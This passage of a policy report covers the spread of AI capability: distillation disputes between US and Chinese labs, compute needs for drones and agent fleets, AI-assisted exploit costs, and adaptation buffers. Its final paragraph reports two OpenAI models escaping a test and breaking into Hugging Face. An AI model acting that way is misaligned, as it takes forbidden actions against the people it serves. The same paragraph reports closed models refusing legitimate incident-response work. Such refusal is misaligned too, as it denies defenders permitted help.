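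6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about nine days for this training. But Alibaba had first trained the underlying model on some 18 trillion tokens, which took about 4,500 times as much compute. Distillation takes little compute only when someone has already trained a capable student. A small group that can download both the student and the examples can skip that earlier training, but a developer that wants to approach the frontier has to train a very large student itself.

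The overall compute savings from distillation are much harder to estimate. In the Qwen experiment, the saving was several-fold measured by GPQA and more than a hundredfold measured by MATH, too large a difference to put much confidence in either figure. Epoch AI also looks at evidence from wider sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56 percent of the time. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

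Some abilities are hard to copy through distillation. To do long tasks with tools, such as repairing a large program, a model usually has to practise and learn from its own mistakes, so a follower still has to build the practice environments and pay for the practice. A leader can also keep its best model away from the public. Amodei of Anthropic thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. That limit is plausible for imitation alone, but it would not apply to a developer that used a distilled model as the starting point for its own inventions.

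### The accusations of 2026

American companies and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission. On 12 February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was doing so. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and published figures. Asia Times reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba in June. In September, Anthropic said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that seven Chinese laboratories had distilled its Claude models since the first disclosure.

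The table converts Anthropic's counts into tokens using Epoch AI's rough figure of 10,000 per exchange. The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | To February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | To February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | To February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
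| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 billion |

DeepSeek's total in February was smaller than the 4 billion tokens it had used to teach the Qwen models, so those exchanges alone can hardly explain the quality of its models. The later totals could explain more. Alibaba's would be about a tenth of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, and much of it consisted of worked reasoning and programming, which is more useful for training, per token, than ordinary web pages. However, the totals are upper limits on the text used for training, because a laboratory would not keep every answer.

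Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Other companies confirmed some of the findings. Outsiders cannot check the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Still, the detail makes it likely that the exchanges took place on roughly the stated scale.

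Anthropic also reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If that is right, anyone who judged Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may sometimes have been judging Claude. Testers can avoid the problem by running the published weights themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The dispute became a diplomatic one over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’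 Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Several researchers said there was no evidence for the accusation, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The technique is common, since developers routinely distil their own models, but the complaint is about distilling other developers' models without permission. The Jamestown Foundation, however, found Chinese papers that openly discuss imitating the reasoning of Western models.

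The strongest form of the claim about Fable 5 is hard to accept because Anthropic released that model only about five weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to polish a nearly finished model, but not to build most of it. Anthropic itself reported in September that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to older Opus models. There is much better evidence for the broader charge that Moonshot learned a good deal from Claude over many months.

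Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If both charges are true, K3 is poor evidence that copying can replace chips, because Moonshot had more chips than the rules allowed. In September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of systematically stealing AI models (OECD, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models*, 2026). On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

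### What did the copying achieve?

None of these documents measures how much the American outputs improved the Chinese models. *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026) explains that this is difficult because a proper test would require training the same model twice, once with those outputs and once without. Outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' starting models nor their data, and repeating the training at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

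Comparing finished models does not settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. That could be because programming skill is easier to distil, or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS therefore relies partly on behaviour, and argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to put so much effort into something that did not benefit them. This is a fair reason to think that distillation helps, but a weaker reason to think that it helps a lot, since collecting answers costs far less than buying chips and a company would do it even for a modest improvement. CNAS's stronger point is that when an American model writes or grades training examples, American data centres do the computing, and the Chinese laboratory can keep its own scarce chips for something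 else. Other Chinese developers can then distil from the first one's published model without contacting an American company.

Anthropic defends chip controls by arguing that observers are wrong to take China's progress as proof that the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The Qwen arithmetic suggests that the second claim is true of training a frontier-sized student but not of distillation as such. The first claim may well be right, but it gives up premise 3 of the chip strategy, that capability stays with those who paid for it. The lag that matters to a government is its rivals' actual lag, including whatever they gain by copying.

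Kimi K3.1 Pro at first seemed to offer evidence on whether distillation was essential to Moonshot's progress. Anthropic said in its September report that it was introducing new defences against the techniques Moonshot had used. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and by Raschka's measure the model was only 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in November. If distillation had been essential and the defences had worked, one might have expected a weaker model.

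However, this is a poor test. At most eight weeks separated the report from the release, and Moonshot could still use the answers it had collected between May and July. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it would inherit whatever K3 had learned. We also don't know whether the defences were fully in place or effective by then, or whether Moonshot had turned to other American models. Moonshot may no longer need Claude, or it may have already collected enough of Claude's answers. A better test would be a new base model whose developer began collecting data after several American companies had tightened their defences. If such models fell further behind than K3 did, reduced distillation would be the likely reason.

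### When the richer side copies

Methods and models also spread from laboratories with few chips to those with many, and from China to the United States. This reverse diffusion resembles the American copying of Iran's Shahed drone more closely than distillation does.

One of DeepSeek's most influential inventions is GRPO, a way of training a model by trial and error that it published in 2024. The standard method before it used a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt should go. GRPO does without the second model. The model being trained answers each problem several times, and the program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

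advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the correct one more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. Leaving out the second model saves memory and computing time, which is useful to a laboratory short of chips.

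In 2025, Nvidia, the leading American chipmaker, trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's licence expressly allows this kind of distillation. Nvidia then trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra further with GRPO, a method also developed in China, using a large number of its own chips. It reported that the resulting model outperformed R1 on several reasoning tests.

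Another DeepSeek method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about earlier text while it generates more. DeepSeek reported that this cut the memory needed for that data by 93 percent compared with its previous large model. Moonshot adopted the method for Kimi K2. OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their models for outsiders to know whether they use either technique, but nothing prevents them from doing so.

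American companies have also built products directly on Chinese models. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that Chinese censorship had suppressed. Fortune (2026) gives three more recent examples. The programming-tools company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. The delivery company DoorDash assigns lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, which came out in July. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude.

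By Epoch AI's test, the spread of methods probably adds to the American lead. A published technique that makes DeepSeek three times as efficient can do the same for a laboratory with ten times the chips, and the gap stays tenfold. If the technique works better at large scale, the gap grows. DeepSeek benefits only until its rivals adopt the method, which doesn't take long when it publishes the details. Britain's shipyards gave it an advantage over France in ironclads similar to the one that more chips give American laboratories.

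The products are a more mixed case. Cursor and Thinking Machines saved money by not building everything themselves, which strengthens American industry as a whole. But American frontier developers lose each customer who chooses a Chinese model. Fortune lists prices per million output tokens of $50 for Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. A company that needs a billion output tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable or $870 for DeepSeek, and for routine work it may not notice much difference in quality.

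Frontier developers buy chips partly with revenue from customers, so cheap substitutes could eventually reduce the spending that keeps the compute gap wide. There is little sign of this yet, as OpenAI and Anthropic still earn far more from AI than their Chinese competitors. Competition from substitutes will probably be strongest for work where last year's capability is good enough, and weakest where customers will pay for the best model available.

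## How much computing does AI-enabled mass need?

Anyone who downloads or copies a model still has to run it. A drone can steer itself into a tank with a computer smaller than a bank card, but running 100,000 AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through long tasks, takes thousands of data-centre chips or more. Cheap mass in AI therefore resembles cheap mass in drones only for some uses.

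### Small models on drones

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by watching its camera feed, but jamming often breaks the radio link just before the drone reaches its target. A guidance module addresses this by recognising the target in the video, tracking it from frame to frame and steering the drone without the pilot.

YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a popular open-source image-recognition model, gives an idea of the computing involved. It has about 3 million weights, which fit in a few megabytes, and needs roughly 9 billion operations to examine one picture. At 30 pictures a second, it needs

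30 × 9 × 10⁹ = 2.7 × 10¹¹ operations a second

That is a little more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses to read or write a single token. Training also takes little computing. If a developer trains on 100,000 pictures 100 times, and each picture takes about three times as many operations as it does when running the model, training takes 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need less than five minutes.

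Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, is the fullest account of how Ukraine uses such models. She found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, often starting from open-source software, so that the models run on cheap chips and developers can update them quickly. Drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones without it. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

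If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If a $300 guidance module raises the hit rate to 75 percent, the cost per hit falls to about $1,070. But the hit rates come from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have an incentive to report high figures.

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, or about a million drones. Breaking Defense (2025) called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems far too high. If AI guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent for half of 2 million drones, total hits roughly triple.

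Full autonomy, in which a drone finds and chooses its own targets, is much harder. CSIS reported in March 2025 that it had not yet reached the battlefield, mainly because the AI was not good enough. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) attributes this to the limited computing power that a small drone can carry. Both explanations may be right, since a better model would probably need a better chip. The Institute for the Study of War distinguishes predictable tasks that need little processing power, such as locking on to a target, from more advanced ones. It describes both Russia and Ukraine as still working towards drones that rely fully on AI.

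Governments restrict the small chips too. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have banned sales of most processors to Russia. Yet in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots, in Russia's V2U attack drone. China has banned sales of key drone parts and microelectronics to Ukraine, but Bondar told GZERO Media that Ukrainian manufacturers still get both Chinese and American components. Like the controls on parts for Russia's Geran drones, these controls are weak because the chips are small and have many civilian buyers.

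According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a Ukrainian drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes its AI software much harder to copy. For open-weight language models, the hardware is harder to copy, because anyone can download the software but few can make the chips.

### The argument of "The LLM Mirage"

Gupta and Reddie use Ukraine's drones to argue against regulating AI by training compute. They call the belief that national security risks grow in proportion to the compute used to train large language models the "LLM mirage." They trace it to scaling laws, which made compute look like the most reliable predictor of performance, and to reports of abilities appearing suddenly in larger models, which made governments fear that a rival would cross some threshold. Chips were also easy to count and license. They think officials were right that compute limits who can do frontier research,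 but wrong to conclude that it measures how dangerous a system is as a weapon.

Gupta and Reddie argue that this gives false reassurance, because strict controls on the largest systems leave other routes open. One route is to train more efficiently on permitted chips, as the Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek did for Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1. Another is to build a small system for one military task. Ukraine's drone models have only millions of weights and run on Jetson Orins, which Gupta and Reddie describe as roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. That ratio fits the largest Orin module, and the smallest is several times slower. They take the Ukrainian example from Bondar's report, so it is not independent evidence.

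Their other military example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to pick out radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a model would not need to be close to the frontier. But the dataset is better evidence that somebody wanted to build such a system than that a working weapon exists.

Gupta and Reddie also think compute limits are politically fragile. The US government never defined precisely what the limits were meant to prevent, so officials could loosen them without showing that the danger had fallen. Debates about security then turned into bargaining over industrial advantage.

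They propose to define AI weaponisation by intent and capability instead. A system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain "a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict", or to make either substantially easier. It would also count if it could be used in these ways immediately or after trivial changes, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not count.

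The definition borrows from international humanitarian law, which requires states to consider how they would use a new weapon and what effects it would have, not just what it is made of. It also reflects the economics of cheap mass, since a small model that helps an inexpensive drone destroy an expensive ship may matter more in war than a huge chatbot.

Gupta and Reddie want officials to apply the definition by continually testing what systems can do. Each test, or "live benchmark", would specify the data, scoring, conditions and hardware. A cyber test, for example, would count working attacks in a sealed environment, and a military one might measure how well a model recognises targets when its sensors are damaged. Chipmakers would have to provide new hardware for testing before getting an export licence, and companies with large private datasets would have to provide samples. CAISI, the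 US government's AI testing centre, would design the tests and run them on secure public computers. If the tests showed that mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its limits immediately.

### Is training compute really a mirage?

Gupta and Reddie are right about drones. Training the small model in the example above takes about 370 million times less compute than the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many student projects.

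Cyberattacks are a more complicated case. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that its developer, Z.ai, attributes all its gains to further training of that model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its score on a cyber index rose from 41 to 64 percent. An official who looked only at model size would have missed both improvements, which supports Gupta and Reddie.

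But these are very large general-purpose models. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to *Z.ai’s open-weights GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5* (2026), and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, another general-purpose model. Large-scale training does not guarantee that a model will be good at cyberattacks, but the best current models for cyberattacks seem to require it. Training compute may therefore be a poor measure of danger but still help governments identify which developers could build such a model.

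The DeepSeek example is also weaker than it looks. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the American limits. This is good evidence that the limits were in the wrong place, but not that compute was unimportant.

A problem with the proposed definition is that it depends on what counts as a trivial change. Ukrainian companies start from open-source vision models, and retraining one to recognise tanks might take a few hours. If that counts as trivial, the definition covers a vast range of ordinary software, but if it doesn't, the definition leaves out the software from which engineers build drone guidance.

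Officials would learn more from live benchmarks than from a compute threshold, but only about systems they can obtain, and the Russian army will not submit its drones for testing. If a foreign developer publishes a dangerous model, officials can use test results to warn defenders, but they cannot recall the weights. A compute threshold, despite its faults, can apply before training begins. Gupta and Reddie want to keep such thresholds and use test results to set them, which would improve on both a fixed threshold and no threshold.

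### Harms that take only a few runs

Some dangerous uses need a capable model but not many copies of it. An attacker may need only one way into a widely used program, and a military headquarters may need only a few good plans. Weapons research can take just a few runs of a model, although the laboratory work that follows may be much harder.

GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser, an example of this kind of use, cost about $1,000 for each release. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report spending more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary work. They spent around $100,000 more on Google's Chrome without success.

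An attacker with $1,000 could rent a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful chips, for about 42 hours. This assumes $3 an hour per chip, the top of the $2.26 to $3.00 range given in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*. GLM-5.3 would fit on the server, since its weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about a third of the memory. Export controls are unlikely to keep so little computing from a determined group, especially if the group can rent the chips instead of buying them.

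The failure on Chrome suggests that spending more does not always make up for a weaker model. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and the attacker has $100,000, enough for 100 attempts. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 percent, the attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once, but at 0.01 percent the chance of any success is only about 1 percent. A better model can raise p, so model quality may matter more than the number of chips for attacks like these. But Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a more capable open model might still succeed against Chrome.

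Z.ai's own tests also suggest that frontier models still matter. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at developing attacks from real flaws. Defenders also benefit from cheap runs. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 helped Chinese security teams find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

### What one copy of a large model needs

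Moonshot has published Kimi K3's dimensions, so anyone can estimate what it takes to run. K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that many of its weights are grouped into blocks called experts. It has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, along with some shared parts, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active for any one token. The next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all the weights in memory, which takes about 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) per weight.

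Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic for each token is

2 × 104 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations, or about 0.2 trillion

The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that sells access to chips. It is that large partly because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at more than four bits per weight.

A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the file. Chips usually come in servers of eight, and Spheron says it ran Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same file size, on one such server. The older H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 12 of them, which takes two servers. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for running the model efficiently, but it can work with fewer.

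At SemiAnalysis' prices, eight B300s cost $18 to $24 an hour, or roughly $160,000 to $210,000 a year. Many companies and almost any government could afford that. But the chips wouldn't fit on a small drone, since each draws about a kilowatt or more. A drone would have to reach the model by radio, and onboard guidance is meant to keep drones working when they lose their radio link.

### From one copy to 100,000 agents

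Two simple estimates of the chips needed for 100,000 agents give very different answers. If every agent had its own copy of Kimi K3 on eight chips, the fleet would need 800,000. But one copy can serve many agents at once, so this is far too high. The other estimate counts only arithmetic. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, the fleet needs

100,000 × 50 × 2.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 10¹⁸ operations a second

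A thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this if they were never idle, but in practice they are idle much of the time.

A measurement by vLLM (2026), which develops a widely used program for running models, falls between the two. Sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips served 48 Kimi K3 agents at once, generally at more than 60 tokens a second per agent. The hardware cost $36.96 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 agents would need about 33,000 chips and cost $77,000 an hour.

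The test replayed real programming sessions, which accounts for much of the difference from the arithmetic estimate. The median request contained 142,000 tokens, mostly a record of the agent's earlier work, while the median reply was 444 tokens. The server can save and reuse over 96 percent of its calculations on the input, but it still has to process up to 5,700 new tokens for a typical reply. It also has to hold the saved results in memory and repeatedly fetch them along with the weights.

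The table applies the same calculation to other models and chips. The last two rows come from NVIDIA, which used a different benchmark with shorter sessions and a lower target speed of 30 tokens a second.

| Model | Chip | Agents per chip | Chips for 100,000 agents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | GB300 | 3 | 33,000 | $77,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | B300 | 12 | 8,300 | $19,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 21 | 4,700 | $11,000 |
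| DeepSeek V4 Pro, shorter sessions | GB300 | 57.5 | 1,700 | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, shorter sessions | H200 | 1.4 | 71,000 | Not given |

The choice of model changes the number of chips needed sevenfold, even in the first three rows, where the sessions are similar. The choice of chip seems to matter even more, although the table probably exaggerates the difference. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and thought the H200s might have more room for improvement. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* gives a larger gap for Kimi K3, but its H200 figure was measured with only about one session at a time, so it is a poor guide to how a fleet would perform.

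Newer chips also make a fleet harder to detect. By Nvidia's figures, 100,000 DeepSeek agents would draw about 38 megawatts on H200s but only 1.6 megawatts on GB300s, before counting cooling and other equipment. A 38-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, but 1.6 megawatts is closer to what a factory uses.

A single AI agent is cheap to run. A Kimi K3 agent costs about 77 cents an hour, so the $35,000 price of one Shahed drone would pay for an agent to work continuously for about five years. But an army can't stockpile hours of agents' work the way it stockpiles drones, so it has to keep or rent enough chips to run the whole fleet at once.

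The cost of running the agents soon exceeds the cost of the final training run. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule implies about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent efficiency and $2 an hour for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would cost about $26 million. Running 100,000 agents would cost that much in two weeks. A user of the published weights avoids the $26 million and whatever Moonshot spent on experiments, but still pays the full running cost.

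Some large tasks don't need a fleet of agents. If an intelligence service used Kimi K3 to read 100 million intercepted messages a day, each 500 tokens long, the arithmetic would occupy only about 120 chips, or perhaps a few hundred allowing for inefficiency. Reading many short messages requires much less of the hardware than keeping track of 100,000 long tasks.

### Where a shortage of chips still matters

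The effect of chip controls depends on both the use and the user.

| Use | Computing needed | What chip controls can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone to its target | One small chip per drone | Make the chip somewhat more expensive |
| Attacking a program or planning an operation | About one server for hours or days | Very little once the weights are public |
| Reading 100 million messages a day | A few hundred chips | Little against a large state |
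| Running 100,000 agents | About 1,700 to 71,000 chips | Raise costs for a large state and exclude many smaller users |
| Running millions of agents | Tens of thousands of new chips, or millions of old ones | Limit even a large state |

China could run 100,000 agents despite the controls. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the 71,000 H200s in the least efficient case would be less than 4 percent of that supply. Chinese users would not have to depend entirely on Nvidia. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot tested K3 on other companies' chips as well as the H200.

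Ten million agents, at 1.4 per chip, would need about 7 million H200s, more than three times China's estimated supply. An American company could run the same number on about 174,000 GB300s. Even if better tuning made the H200s five times as efficient, China would have to devote about 70 percent of its computing power to these agents. The controls still constrain a rival state most at this scale, because they limit how much work it can do with a model it already has.

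Chip controls are less useful against a small group with money. A thousand Kimi K3 agents would need about 330 GB300s and cost $770 an hour, which a criminal organisation could afford if a data centre was willing to rent it the chips. Each chip can also serve a growing number of agents. Artificial Analysis saw ways of running DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release, so the smallest fleet that chip controls can prevent will probably keep growing.

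## What can nonproliferation still achieve, and what else is needed?

Chip controls can delay rivals, but they rarely stop them for good. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a critique of American AI policy, Stout (2026) writes that "at best, export controls buy time." He cites a study which found that export rules the United States introduced in 2007 reduced Chinese imports of the targeted goods at first, but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and what others do in the meantime.

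Signs of a new delay appeared in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November launch date for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. New American limits on rented chips could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies.

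Longer intervals between releases raise the average open-weight lag. Suppose Moonshot always sets the open record and each of its models is two months behind the frontier when it comes out. The lag then averages five months if Moonshot releases a model every six months, and eight months if it releases one every year. Releases from other developers would probably offset part of this increase. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, performs like models about three to four times as large.

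### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI may soon help terrorists to hack infrastructure or make biological weapons. But she doubts that governments can keep such abilities from them indefinitely, because any given capability gets cheaper to reach every year. She distinguishes "frontier targets", such as limiting who can train the best model in the world, from "fixed-capability targets", such as stopping novices from making smallpox. A government can pursue a frontier target by watching the few clusters large enough to train such a model, but for a fixed-capability target, the amount of computing it has to watch for keeps shrinking.

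Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The real nuclear regime already required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

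Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide spread. The buffer can start before anyone releases a model, if tests show clearly enough what is coming:

buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can foresee the capability

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous skill in June and an open model matches it in December. The buffer is six months if defenders learn of the skill in June, but eleven if they had clear warning from tests in January. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer without restricting anyone. Toner also favours modest efforts to delay the point when open models catch up, such as keeping new frontier models closed for a while.

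*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies should also work on reducing the harm.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in 2026 tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, the open model GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Answering test questions is easier than succeeding in a laboratory, but most of that buffer has probably gone.

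### Are four to seven months enough?

Open models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by about four to seven months in mid-2026. How much defenders can do in that time depends on how quickly owners install fixes. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix in each period h, then after t months

share still vulnerable = (1/2)^(t/h)

The table applies this to some illustrative values of h. The last column uses the 18-month lead that Scharre hopes for.

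| Time to fix half the machines | Vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Under 1% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2 months | 25% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% | 13% |
| 2 years | 89% | 82% | 59% |

Browsers and phones, which mostly update themselves, are closest to the first row. Many hospitals and utilities are in the lower rows. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Two months after Microsoft published a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. A serious flaw was also found in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and in 2022 an American government review board estimated that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade.

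The calculation also assumes that someone has already found and fixed the flaw. Early access to the best closed models helps defenders do this, which is why Anthropic let technology companies use Mythos before its general release. But attackers can also learn from the fixes, as they did in GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. A delay of four to seven months is probably enough for software that a few large companies maintain and update automatically. Even 18 months would leave many machines exposed if their owners rarely update them. For such cases, Toner suggests measures such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning for recovery after a large attack.

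Biological defence is slower still. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and even with an enormous effort, American regulators did not authorise the first vaccine until eleven months later. Producing and giving out the doses took much of the following year. A few extra months of delay would not have let anyone make the vaccine in advance, since nobody can make a vaccine for a specific virus before knowing which virus it is.

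The delay also gives time for more general preparations. Toner mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and factories that can scale up vaccine production quickly. A government could fill a warehouse with masks within seven months, but it is unlikely to develop a new class of drugs in that time. Delay is therefore most valuable in biology, where an attack could kill the most people, but that is also where it falls furthest short of what is needed. Toner warns that very rapid progress could bring several such threats at once, and that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models more dangerous.

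### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 led to a public dispute over these questions. According to Stout, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026).

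Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on 24 July against restricting open models. It had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google signed after first abstaining, while Anthropic did not sign.

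NVIDIA's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that open models let more organisations build on advanced AI, keep prices down and make customers less dependent on one supplier. Its best argument about security is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from the same month. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. An open model, GLM-5.2, helped the company work out what had happened.

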